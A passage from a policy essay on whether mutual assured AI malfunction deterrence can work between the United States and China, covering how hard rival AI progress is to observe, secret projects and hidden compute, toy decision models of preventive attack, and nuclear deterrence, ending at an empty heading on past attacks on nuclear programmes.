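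In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM's proponents rely too heavily on tracking computing power, chips and data centres, when new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and had developed for considerably less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

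A developer's best model may also be one that outsiders have never used. According to Brundage, companies around 2023 sometimes held back new models for many months, but by 2025 they typically allowed only days or weeks for outside testing before a release. Competition explains part of this change, which made public models a better guide to private ones. But a developer whose AI was speeding up its research might prefer to keep its best model private, and any delay would then hide more progress. If models came out three months after completion and progress became five times faster, the public models would trail the private ones by fifteen months of progress at the old pace.

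The pace of automated research is probably the hardest thing to judge from outside. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks how much computing power the most worrying capabilities will need. Rivals might notice in time if these capabilities need a large pre-training run, which builds a new model, but they might get no warning if a little post-training, which improves an existing model, is enough. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that developers themselves have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Even a spy with full access to a laboratory could not learn this in advance.

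### Who can spy on whom

Espionage can still reveal a lot, and China probably has the easier task. Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because American projects are unlikely to have good enough security to hide their technical work. Brundage cites RAND research that found leading companies were years away from being able to keep out sophisticated state attackers. Arnold thinks American spies would find Chinese laboratories much harder to penetrate, since the state watches its citizens closely and firms must assist the government on request. But China has more places to watch, because at least a dozen American laboratories are building frontier models, and Chinese firms reveal some of their own secrets by publishing open models.

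As the laggard, China could watch the American lead grow and judge its size fairly accurately. As the leader, the United States might not know whether China was about to catch up, so it would be more likely to attack over a threat that did not exist, or to be overtaken without warning. If China took the lead, the United States would have a less accurate view of that lead than China would have of an American one.

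Arnold warns that a state that gains access to monitor a rival's AI progress can also use it to steal the rival's methods. A rival that finds an intruder in its training cluster cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to observe, steal or sabotage. Arnold also notes that botched spying missions during the Cold War sometimes came close to causing a dangerous escalation.

Some supporters of MAIM would nevertheless accept a degree of insecurity. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress. Delaney follows the same reasoning when he suggests that companies forgo the highest level of cybersecurity. He thinks a rival that can see into a project and disrupt it by hacking is less likely to resort to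 missiles.

### What China would believe

Even with good intelligence about American AI, Beijing would not know what that AI will lead to. Delaney argues in an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper that spies can track current work, but nobody has experience of superintelligence from which to predict its effects. China could therefore understand American models accurately and still fail to see a threat to its independence.

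Chinese scepticism about large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, makes this more likely. Delaney writes that if the sceptics are influential but wrong, China might put its effort into other designs, partly because it is short of computing power, and then be surprised when the American approach succeeds. Its spies might have reported the progress correctly to officials who did not think it mattered.

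Doubt of this kind restrains the laggard while it lasts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reaches a similar conclusion with a model of racing. When both sides in the model are sure superintelligence is possible and don't weigh catastrophe heavily enough, the laggard becomes desperate and the frontrunner self-confident. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Neither side can attack in this model, so it is only indirect evidence about strikes.

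This doubt becomes dangerous if it lasts until the leader is close to success. By then, officials would have missed the period when mild sabotage might have been enough, and would have to choose between a severe attack and accepting the result. How much time they had would depend on the speed of progress. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably leave China time to notice and respond. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power, partly because he thinks its awareness will grow greatly in the coming years.

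### Attacking too early and noticing too late

A laggard that misjudges its rival's progress could start a needless war over a false alarm, or lose its independence by missing a real bid for dominance. Arnold illustrates both errors with the United States as the observer. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and learn of it only after China had superintelligence.

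No clear threshold separates these cases. MIRI points out that AI abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research. A laggard that treated every such improvement as a warning would be alarmed by commercial products. If it waited for proof that AI was doing research without human help, it might have very little time left to act. MIRI would prefer to set the threshold much earlier, at chip manufacturing or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these. That would reduce the risk of noticing too late but increase the risk of false alarms.

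Arnold argues that fast progress makes the laggard's choice worse. Suppose its spies report that the leader is close to a breakthrough. The laggard can wait for better evidence and risk the breakthrough coming first, or it can attack and risk retaliation. If it thinks domination would be worse than war, it will lean towards attacking on weak evidence. The leader may realize this and attack first because it believes the laggard suspects a breakthrough is close, whether or not one is. Arnold calls this a "preemptive spiral". In such a crisis, poor visibility gives both sides a reason to strike.

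Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race itself and not MAIM, as they do for the risk of premature attacks. They also think deterrence would push states towards transparency by giving governments a strong reason to accept inspections, which they would otherwise be slow to do.

The first part of this reply defends MAIM but concedes Arnold's point about the risk of a mistaken attack. MIRI has raised an objection that applies to the second part. If a laggard threatens to sabotage dangerous projects unless it is allowed to inspect them, it can't carry out the threat without knowing which projects are dangerous, which is what it needed the inspections to find out. It could instead threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry, but that would be closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist. The objection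 weakens the case for transparency obtained by threats, but not for transparency that both sides want.

### Is a long wait or a fast race more dangerous?

Arnold worries about both ignorance and speed, while Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about which is the main danger. Kreps argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is an extended "pre-AGI zone", in which states do not know each other's abilities, intentions or limits. She compares it to the early nuclear age, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 under deep uncertainty. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly could be safer, as long as the main governments and companies can follow each other's progress. Once built, AGI might even help by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

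Brundage expects the speed of AI progress to make the uncertainty worse. In his view, a state that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent could feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even on incomplete information. He calls this pre-emptive war, although the motive would be preventive. Cold War governments had years to develop the theory of mutual assured destruction, set up contacts between their armed forces and agree on confidence-building measures. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, which might leave no time for any of this.

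They also disagree about dates. Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so for her a slow approach meant decades of crises. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Whether a faster transition is safer depends on how much it raises the yearly risk of a war by mistake. If that risk were 2% a year for twenty years, the total would be about 33%. Compressing the same transition into two years would be safer only if the yearly risk stayed below about 18%, roughly nine times the slower rate. Kreps's argument holds only if the risk rises by less than that, and Brundage's concerns are reasons to think it might rise by more.

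Her argument also depends on the assumption of moderate transparency, under which outsiders can see test results and the scale of training even if the designs stay secret. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress while its rival does not. Competition strong enough to produce a fast race also gives both sides more reason to hide their progress. An open, fast race might be safer than a secret, slow one, but a race that is both fast and secret would combine the dangers that Kreps and Brundage describe.

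### When better information makes an attack more likely

Openness can correct a false alarm or confirm a real threat. Suppose the laggard loses 100 if the leader is making a real bid for dominance and nobody stops it. If the laggard attacks, it loses 30 and has a 50% chance of stopping a real bid. If *p* is the probability that the bid is real, the laggard loses 100*p* on average by waiting and 30 + 50*p* by attacking. It therefore attacks if it thinks *p* is above 60%.

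Now suppose the laggard can get a report on the leader's project that is right nine times in ten. Without the report, an alarmed laggard that puts *p* at 70% attacks, and a sceptical one that puts it at 30% waits. A report that the project is harmless lowers the alarmed laggard's estimate to about 21%, so it holds back. A report that the bid is real raises the sceptical laggard's estimate to about 79%, so it attacks. If their initial estimates are accurate on average, 100 such situations would turn out as follows.

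| Laggard's first estimate | Information | Attacks | Attacks on harmless projects | Real bids it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No report | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| 70% | Report | 66 | 3 | 7 |
| 30% | No report | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | Report | 34 | 7 | 3 |

The report reduces total errors in both cases, but it makes an attack less likely only when the laggard was already alarmed. If Delaney is right about Chinese scepticism, China currently resembles the sceptical laggard, and a clearer view of American progress could give it more reason to attack. Delaney accepts this, since he advises people who prefer MAIM to an American race that one way to bring MAIM about is to raise China's concern about the race to superintelligence. The example leaves out the effect these people hope for, which is that a leader may decide not to make a bid if it knows others can see it.

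Information about a leader's AI program can also help a rival attack it. Mueller notes that a state that shares technology and develops it openly may ease a rival's suspicions but will tend to improve the rival's ability to attack. In another chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that inspections intrusive enough to check military uses of AI could expose algorithms, training data and military vulnerabilities. If the details in a report raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 75%, the laggard would attack whenever it put *p*, the chance of a real bid, above 40%. A laggard that put *p* at 50% would then attack, even if it had learned nothing new about the leader's intentions. Disclosing test results and the total scale of training would carry less of this risk than disclosing a cluster's location or cooling layout, because test results and scale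 help a rival judge the lead without showing it where to strike.

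## What happens when a lead is built in secret?

A rival that can follow a leader's progress has time to act before the lead becomes final. A leader can try to take that time away by hiding its work until it is finished.

### The appeal of a fait accompli

A fait accompli is a gain completed before the other side can respond, so that side must accept the result or start a larger fight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without provoking major wars, explains why this appeals to an ambitious state. A state that wants to undo the gain has to take the next violent step, and it knows that people will blame it for the war that follows.

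The tactic is common in disputes over land. The article cites the political scientist Dan Altman, who found that since the First World War states have been about nine times more likely to gain territory by fait accompli than by coercive threat. States that attempt conquest now tend to seize a small region and then try to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice about his latest book. The tactic can also bring larger gains in a single act, and War on the Rocks gives the example of Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn, but Egypt kept the canal.

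These cases are an uncertain guide to a secret bid for superintelligence. A small seizure usually succeeds because the victim loses too little to justify a war. A laggard facing a decisive strategic advantage would stand to lose everything, so the leader could rely only on the change being irreversible. If the secret came out a few months early, the laggard would be frightened and still able to act.

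### The model of Debs and Monteiro

Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given, and the two sides decide how to respond. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts come from a state's own military investments. Because the state chooses whether to invest, fear of an attack can deter it from doing so.

The argument has four steps. One state decides whether to invest in power. Its rival then receives a possibly imperfect signal about that decision. The rival decides whether to attack before the investment matures. If it does not attack, any investment matures and shifts the balance of power.

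A simplified example shows how the signal matters. Suppose the finished investment would be worth 20 to the investor, and the rival would lose 20. Investing costs 2. The rival can always stop the investment by attacking, but it would lose 8 by doing so and the investor would lose 10.

If the rival can see everything, it will attack any such investment, because it would lose 8 by attacking and 20 by allowing the shift. The investor would then lose 12, so it does not invest, and the rival has nothing to attack. If the rival would lose only 5 from the shift, it would accept it. Either way there is no war, which is why Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, writes that peace always prevails when the decision is perfectly transparent. MAIM rests on similar reasoning.

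Now suppose the rival discovers an investment only half the time and never sees false evidence of one. If it attacked only when it had evidence, investing would yield an average gain of 3, so the investor would always invest. But then the rival should attack every time, even without evidence. If the rival always attacked, investing would be pointless, and the rival would have no reason to attack.

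In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict the other. With these numbers, the investor invests about 57% of the time, and a rival that has found nothing attacks 60% of the time. A hundred such situations would turn out roughly as follows.

| Investor | Rival | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Invests | Finds evidence and attacks | 29 |
| Invests | Finds nothing but attacks | 17 |
| Invests | Finds nothing and waits | 11 |
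| Does not invest | Finds nothing but attacks | 26 |
| Does not invest | Finds nothing and waits | 17 |

The fait accompli succeeds in 11 cases. In 26, the rival attacks a state that has done nothing, because a well-hidden programme would also leave no evidence. After finding nothing, the rival still sees a 40% chance that a programme exists, which is just high enough to make an attack worthwhile. Real governments do not choose at random, so the percentages are better read as a measure of how uncertain each side has to be about the other.

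Peace is possible even with imperfect visibility. In the example, the investor gives up once the rival has more than a 60% chance of finding out. Reducing the attacker's losses has a mixed effect. If the rival lost 4 instead of 8 by attacking, a suspicion of 20% would justify an attack. The investor would then invest only a third of the time, but attacks on innocent states would rise from 26 to 40 in every hundred cases. Covert cyber sabotage carries small losses for the attacker, so it could discourage secret programmes but still hit many states that had none.

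### How far a secret AI project could get

Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements have tried to estimate how much computing power a state could hide. They often measure it in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, so the largest hidden cluster could contain roughly a million chips at most, or 5% of the total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

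Other estimates come from Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, which designed it, thinks inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. Under Plan A, both governments would be helping the inspectors, so a rival working alone today would find less.

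A secret project would also need a covert supply of electricity. A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce as much, so a state might be able to generate that power covertly. A million chips would need about 1.3 gigawatts. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the project would cost at least $65 billion, and keeping every site below 100 megawatts would require at least thirteen sites. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that many small sites could add up to a significant amount of computing power.

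The site must also stay hidden from inspectors and from satellites, which can detect its heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train models on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. The main obstacle is maintenance, because large training runs currently need technicians to work on the hardware by hand. Hardware in a disused mine would be easier to maintain. An ordinary industrial building would be easier to disguise than a mine, since deliveries and staff would attract little notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden sites with strong security. *How to Catch a GPU* describes hiding a cluster of 100,000 chips as difficult but not impossible.

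If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second and the project achieved a third of that speed in practice, such a cluster could repeat the training computation Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 in about six months, and the much smaller run behind Kimi K2.5 in two days. A secret project could therefore follow the leaders at some distance, especially if it copied their methods.

Getting ahead would be harder, because AI research also needs computing power to run experiments and any AI systems that do the research. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. Because new algorithms may spread to a secret project but chips do not, a laggard is unlikely to overtake the leader from a hidden site unless its algorithms are much better.

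People can also reveal a secret project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a state could spend years attacking one, with hackers probing its network, spies recruiting staff at every level, and engineers studying the site's power use and electromagnetic emissions. If AI systems did most of the research, the project would employ fewer people who might talk, though it would still need technicians.

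The leader would also have to keep its secret after building the AI, until it had working weapons. Mueller and Fearon both expect a delay between the two. A government might hide a model for the months this takes, but hiding the factories that built thousands of missile interceptors would be far harder. Cyberweapons need no factories, so a secret lead could become useful in cyberwarfare first. In most other fields, the rival would probably discover the lead while the leader was still turning it into military power, and could still attack.

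### Keeping the best model inside the company

A leader does not need to hide its chips in a mine, because it can hide what its known data centres are doing. In 404 Media's article, Epoch AI admits that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much they use it, since some deals between AI companies and the buildings' owners are secret. A rival could have photographs of every American data centre and still not know that one of them was running an automated AI researcher.

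An unreleased model can thus have much the same effect as a secret project, with far less effort. But it is probably harder to keep secret for long, because companies have a commercial reason to release their models and many employees would know about an exceptional one.

A company may also hold back an AI system for innocent reasons, because it is still testing the system or considers it too dangerous to sell. From outside, this looks the same as a government concealing a bid for dominance, which puts the company's country in the position of the innocent state in the model. Better security can have the same effect. If an American laboratory with no hostile purpose improved its defences against thieves, and Beijing's chance of detecting a bid for dominance fell from 70% to 50%, the example would change from peace to frequent attacks.

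### Deploying first instead of attacking

A side can also move first without attacking, by deploying a powerful system before it is sure the system is safe. Like a strike, this can keep the rival from winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, identifies a "suicide region" in which both sides have a reason to deploy early even though each expects to lose by it.

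Suppose the first side to deploy wins a prize *V* if its system stays under control, which happens with probability *π*. Otherwise, each side loses *D* in a catastrophe. Deployment costs *I*. The first side's expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*. The second side gets no prize but still shares the risk of catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both expressions and cancels out when a side compares them. Going first therefore beats coming second whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Compared with a world in which nobody deploys, however, going first is worthwhile only if *πV* also covers the expected damage. The suicide region is the range between the two:

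*I* < *πV* < *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*.

The prize, multiplied by the chance of keeping control, exceeds the cost of deployment but is too small to outweigh the danger.

If *V* is 100, *π* is 0.6, *D* is 200 and *I* is 10, going first is worth −30 and coming second −80, so each side deploys, although both would be better off if neither did. If *D* were 1,000, the values would be −350 and −400. The gap would still be 50, so each side would still deploy.

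Tan assumes two equally capable sides that face the same danger. He also assumes that if one side waits, its rival will deploy, and the result depends heavily on this. If the rival instead deploys with probability *r*, and otherwise nobody does, waiting is worth −80*r*, so deploying is better only if *r* is above 37.5%. With a catastrophe of 1,000, *r* would have to be above 87.5%. So a larger catastrophe does make a side less willing to deploy if it thinks its rival might hold back.

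Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, so each side should assume the other is accelerating. He contrasts this with the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose whether to race. He accepts, though, that a leader would have room to be careful if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was far from deploying. Secrecy removes that reassurance, so each side has to guess *r*.

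A leader that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to deploy early, and that reason grows stronger the more it fears catastrophe. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping control. If the leader rates its own chance at 0.6 and the rival's at 0.5, the premium is 20 when *D* is 200 and 100 when *D* is 1,000.

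The laggard's position is less clear. Tan expects that a laggard which learns its rival is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. But if rushing cut its chance of keeping control to 0.3, deploying would be worth −120 in the example, while letting the leader deploy first, with a 0.6 chance of keeping control, would be worth −80. The laggard would then deploy only if it counted domination by the leader as an extra loss of more than about 67, a third of the loss from the catastrophe. It would also need a system close enough to the leader's to win, and without one its only option would be sabotage.

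### Whom secrecy tempts, and to do what

The leader has the most reason to hide its progress, since it is closest to an advantage that nobody could reverse. While the secret holds, the leader has less reason to attack, because it can expect to win by finishing its work. But secrecy gives the laggard more reason to attack. Proof of the lead may arrive only when the advantage is complete, so the laggard has to consider attacking on suspicion.

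How much suspicion remains after the laggard's spies find nothing depends on how good they are. Suppose the laggard first thinks there is a 30% chance that the leader has a hidden system. If its spies would find such a system four times in five, finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 8%. If they would find it only one time in five, the estimate falls only to about 26%. China's spies probably have an easier task than America's, so Beijing could be more reassured when they find nothing. An American government that had fallen behind would have more trouble ruling out a hidden Chinese system, and more reason to strike without evidence.

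A laggard might also hide its work to catch up, and the leader might attack on suspicion. Because the amount of computing power that can be hidden is limited, a secret project could more easily help the laggard catch up than get ahead. This makes the threat less urgent for the leader.

The leader is tempted to build in secret, but secrecy does not make it better off on average. In the earlier example, an investor that can hide its investment expects to lose 6 and its rival expects to lose 8, whereas both would lose nothing if the investment were fully visible. The investor would gain by making itself easier to observe, if the rival believed it was seeing everything.

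## What holds both sides back?

Neither the United States nor China has openly attacked the other's AI programme, although each could find a motive. A state with a motive may still doubt that force would work, fear the response, or not believe that the danger is real.

### Four conditions for a preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), identifies four variables that shape the pressure to attack: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well preventive measures would work, what those measures would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here means either war or a stronger rival making excessive demands. Fearon's model already includes the shift and the cost, but it assumes that victory settles matters for good, whereas Burdette and Demelash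 treat the effectiveness of force as a separate question.

The expected shift matters most when leaders hold several beliefs about AGI at once. According to a finding quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, the risk is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to come quickly and to last for whoever is first. Clark infers that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a state that is behind would feel it had time to catch up.

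An attack's chances of success and its consequences for the attacker depend partly on how developers build AGI. If they need ever larger data centres, a few sites become essential and an attack looks more likely to work. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. The decision to attack also depends on whether a state thinks conflict is inevitable. In the extreme case, it expects to be at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying it. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing is probably milder than that, but a government that already expected a war over Taiwan would see less reason to wait.

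After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. One reason may be that a government would need to be pessimistic on all four counts. If the four conditions were independent and each had a 30% chance of holding, all four would hold less than 1% of the time. But they are not independent, because a single dramatic advance could convince a government both that the shift was large and that it had to act at once.

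Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The abstract of a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats the finding for preventive attacks in general. If so, the leader is the more likely attacker, at least once it has AGI. The finding is a judgement based on scenarios, because no state has had such a monopoly.

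### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

For two nuclear powers, the worst danger in attacking is nuclear retaliation. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not remove this danger. He starts from the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

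Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on how much each side cares as on military strength. A laggard defending its independence would probably outbid a leader that merely wanted dominance. But a laggard that bombed the leader's data centres would face a country defending its own territory, which might bid just as high.

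A leader could escape the auction only by destroying the other side's weapons before they could be used or stopping them in flight. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons and hit them all at nearly the same moment. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, independently of the rest, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13%. At 99.9%, there would still be an 18% chance that at least one survived.

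A real attacker would not know these percentages. Fearon argues that because nobody can test such a strike, even a very capable AI would have no data from which to estimate the odds, and simulations would rest on assumptions that might be badly wrong. Decoys and random movements add to the uncertainty. If a general decides by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict the decision before the order goes out. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be beyond any computer.

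Fearon doubts that hacking would spare an attacker from having to find the weapons, because nuclear forces already keep many of their systems off outside networks and could isolate them more strictly. The effects of an attack on communications would also wear off, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

A missile shield would have to work almost perfectly against an opponent free to design weapons that get around it. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and bombs can be delivered in other ways. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of worry about American missile defences. Fearon notes that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, they could move to large inland lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of the ships and aircraft that hunt them.

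### The case for a disarming AI

Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness, and Hendrycks and colleagues both think that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Finding a submarine means picking a faint pattern out of a lot of data, which AI does well, and automated factories could supply sensors and interceptors in enormous numbers. Geist's argument addresses the search for weapons, so it is weaker against large numbers of sensors and interceptors, which could make up for some errors.

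Rendall and colleagues doubt more generally that anyone can predict what superintelligence cannot do. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that it would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, and they compare human speculation about its limits to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's answer is that if AGI could do anything physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that such powers are impossible.

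Much depends on which side can adapt faster. Fearon accepts that AGI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side changed nothing, but he expects the target to respond, at a speed that depends on politics and organisation. The defender can probably adapt faster, because building decoys, keeping more bombers in the air and disconnecting computers should take less time than producing thousands of interceptors and a worldwide network of sensors. A laggard that did not notice the threat, or could not agree on a response, would lose that advantage.

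The remedies have their own dangers. Fearon mentions missiles programmed before launch that need no further contact, which would be safe from hackers but could not be called back. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Adversaries can also manipulate today's AI systems. A laggard that adopts these remedies could therefore keep its deterrent but make an accidental war more likely.

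Fear of a disarming strike can be dangerous even if the strike would fail. Fearon thinks a premeditated attempt is unlikely, because few leaders would consider the gains worth the risk. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues likewise think unjustified worries could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons restrain the laggard by making an attack on the leader extremely dangerous. They also give the laggard less to fear from staying at peace, since a leader could not easily conquer or disarm it. Nuclear weapons offer less protection for things a country values but would not risk its cities for. Fearon thinks better targeting could help a state with AGI seize disputed territory, and he discusses a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example. A laggard could therefore lose influence,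 wealth and a regional war while keeping its deterrent.

### What would an attack achieve?

An attack also has to change who wins. Sabotage that delays a rival by six months does this only if the attacker would otherwise have lost by less than six months. A laggard that expected to finish nine months behind would still finish three months behind, while a leader that expected the laggard to copy its methods and overtake it by two months would finish four months ahead. Copying tends to help a rival catch up rather than pull far ahead, so a short delay is more likely to be enough for a threatened leader than for a laggard.

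The laggard must also do more damage than the leader. If the leader has 10 units of computing power and the laggard has 2, the laggard must destroy 8 to draw level by destruction alone, while the leader can halve the laggard's capacity by destroying 1. Dispersal widens this difference because the laggard has to reach many more sites, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* already puts the number of AI-related targets in the hundreds. Delaney's view that computing power sits in a few exposed places is compatible with this if the aim is to interrupt one large training run, which is a much smaller task than stopping a whole national programme.

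The United States would probably find it easier than China to rebuild bombed data centres, because it can buy the most advanced chips and China legally cannot. The main exception is its reliance on Taiwan's chip factories, which are within China's reach. American industry depends on them more than Chinese industry does, because export controls have already cut China off from their best products.

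Trained models can also survive an attack. A developer can keep copies far from the data centre that produced them, so destroying the data centre removes only the capacity to run and improve them. Attacks by either side therefore achieve less. Once the laggard has stolen the leader's best model, the leader cannot undo the theft by attacking, though it can still try to destroy the chips the laggard would need to exploit the model. A laggard that relies on copying the leader has another reason not to attack, because it would lose the source of its own progress if it destroyed the leader's laboratories.

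Before anyone has AGI, these obstacles restrain the laggard more than the leader. Afterwards, a leader trying to keep its monopoly has the harder task, because it must hold back every rival for as long as it wants the monopoly to last. If each strike delayed a rival by six months, a five-year delay would take ten strikes. If each strike carried a 5% risk of general war, the total risk would be about 40%. Burdette and Demelash may be right that a monopolist is the most likely attacker, but it could justify a first strike far more easily than a tenth.

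### Retaliation for sabotage and for bombing

Retaliation deters only if the attacker expects it. Kreps and colleagues, summarising Mueller's chapter, note that a large physical strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might stay hidden. A side that would not know whom to punish cannot convincingly threaten to retaliate.

Suppose a successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker. If the attack is a bombing, the victim will certainly know who did it, and a penalty of a little more than 3 is enough to deter it. If it is cyber sabotage and the victim can trace it only three times in ten, the penalty has to be more than 10, over three times what the attacker gained. The attacker may doubt that the victim would respond so harshly to a corrupted training run, especially if the response could start a war.

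Strong defences can discourage attacks by making them seem unlikely to succeed. Fearon notes that if AGI greatly improved hacking, it should also make it much easier to find and fix weaknesses. The leader would get those improvements first, so a laggard's best chance for cyber sabotage may come early. Rendall and colleagues think it is already unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme.

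Fearon describes a less obvious restraint. A military that suspects hackers have got into its systems cannot be confident that a complex operation will work. When something fails, the military may not know whether an enemy or its own engineers caused the fault. If both sides had this problem, each would be somewhat more reluctant to start a fight. But if the leader could find every intruder in its own networks while disabling the laggard's communications, the leader's conventional forces would become much more dangerous, at least for a time.

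Bombing leaves little doubt about who is responsible, and the victim's public would probably demand a response. Even a measured response would tend to hurt the laggard more. If a laggard with 2 units of computing power destroyed 1 of the leader's 10 and the leader destroyed 1 in return, the laggard would fall from a fifth of the leader's capacity to a ninth. It would gain from striking only if it hit something the leader could not replace, or if the leader chose not to respond.

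The leader has less to fear from an equal exchange, but the laggard need not keep the exchange equal. A nuclear-armed laggard that was losing its AI industry could raise the risk of nuclear war, as Fearon's auction suggests. So the threat of retaliation deters both sides from bombing. It deters cyber sabotage much less, and a government that had decided to act would probably start with that.

### If leaders do not believe in superintelligence

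A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction, as Rendall and colleagues expect many to do, has little reason to take any of these risks. For now, this complacency makes preventive war less likely, and it probably restrains China more than the United States, given the Chinese scepticism Delaney reports. Rendall and colleagues still consider it dangerous, because it may also lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

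Clark points out that if government leaders become more likely to attack once they understand how powerful AI might be, then advisers take a risk by informing them. He thinks most people would call it crazy to keep leaders in the dark, but he does not consider that conclusive. Silence would be an unreliable safeguard in any case, because governments can also learn about AI's power from events.

Officials could also change their minds quickly. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a rival's AI is about to give it overwhelming power. They then see evidence that is ten times more likely if this is true than if it is false, such as a rival's model making a major weapons breakthrough with no human help. Their estimate should rise to about 34%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 84%. In the earlier example, fear of domination became a reason for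 war at about 78%. Officials who had been relaxed could pass that level after two such discoveries, with no time to plan a limited response.

Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's best AIs were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each generation rapidly builds a better one. Much therefore depends on how clear the evidence is. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence reports on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and sees no obvious threshold for one. Ambiguous evidence would tend to prolong disbelief that an explosion was under way, while a public demonstration or a leaked test result could end it in days.

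The leader would probably stop doubting the stakes first, because it can test its own system while the laggard still relies on reports. Until the laggard was convinced too, the leader could strike an unprepared rival, but it would have less reason to, since a rival that does not believe in the race is unlikely to sabotage it. The danger from the laggard would rise sharply once it was convinced, and by then the leader might be close to finishing.

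## What do past attacks on nuclear programmes show?

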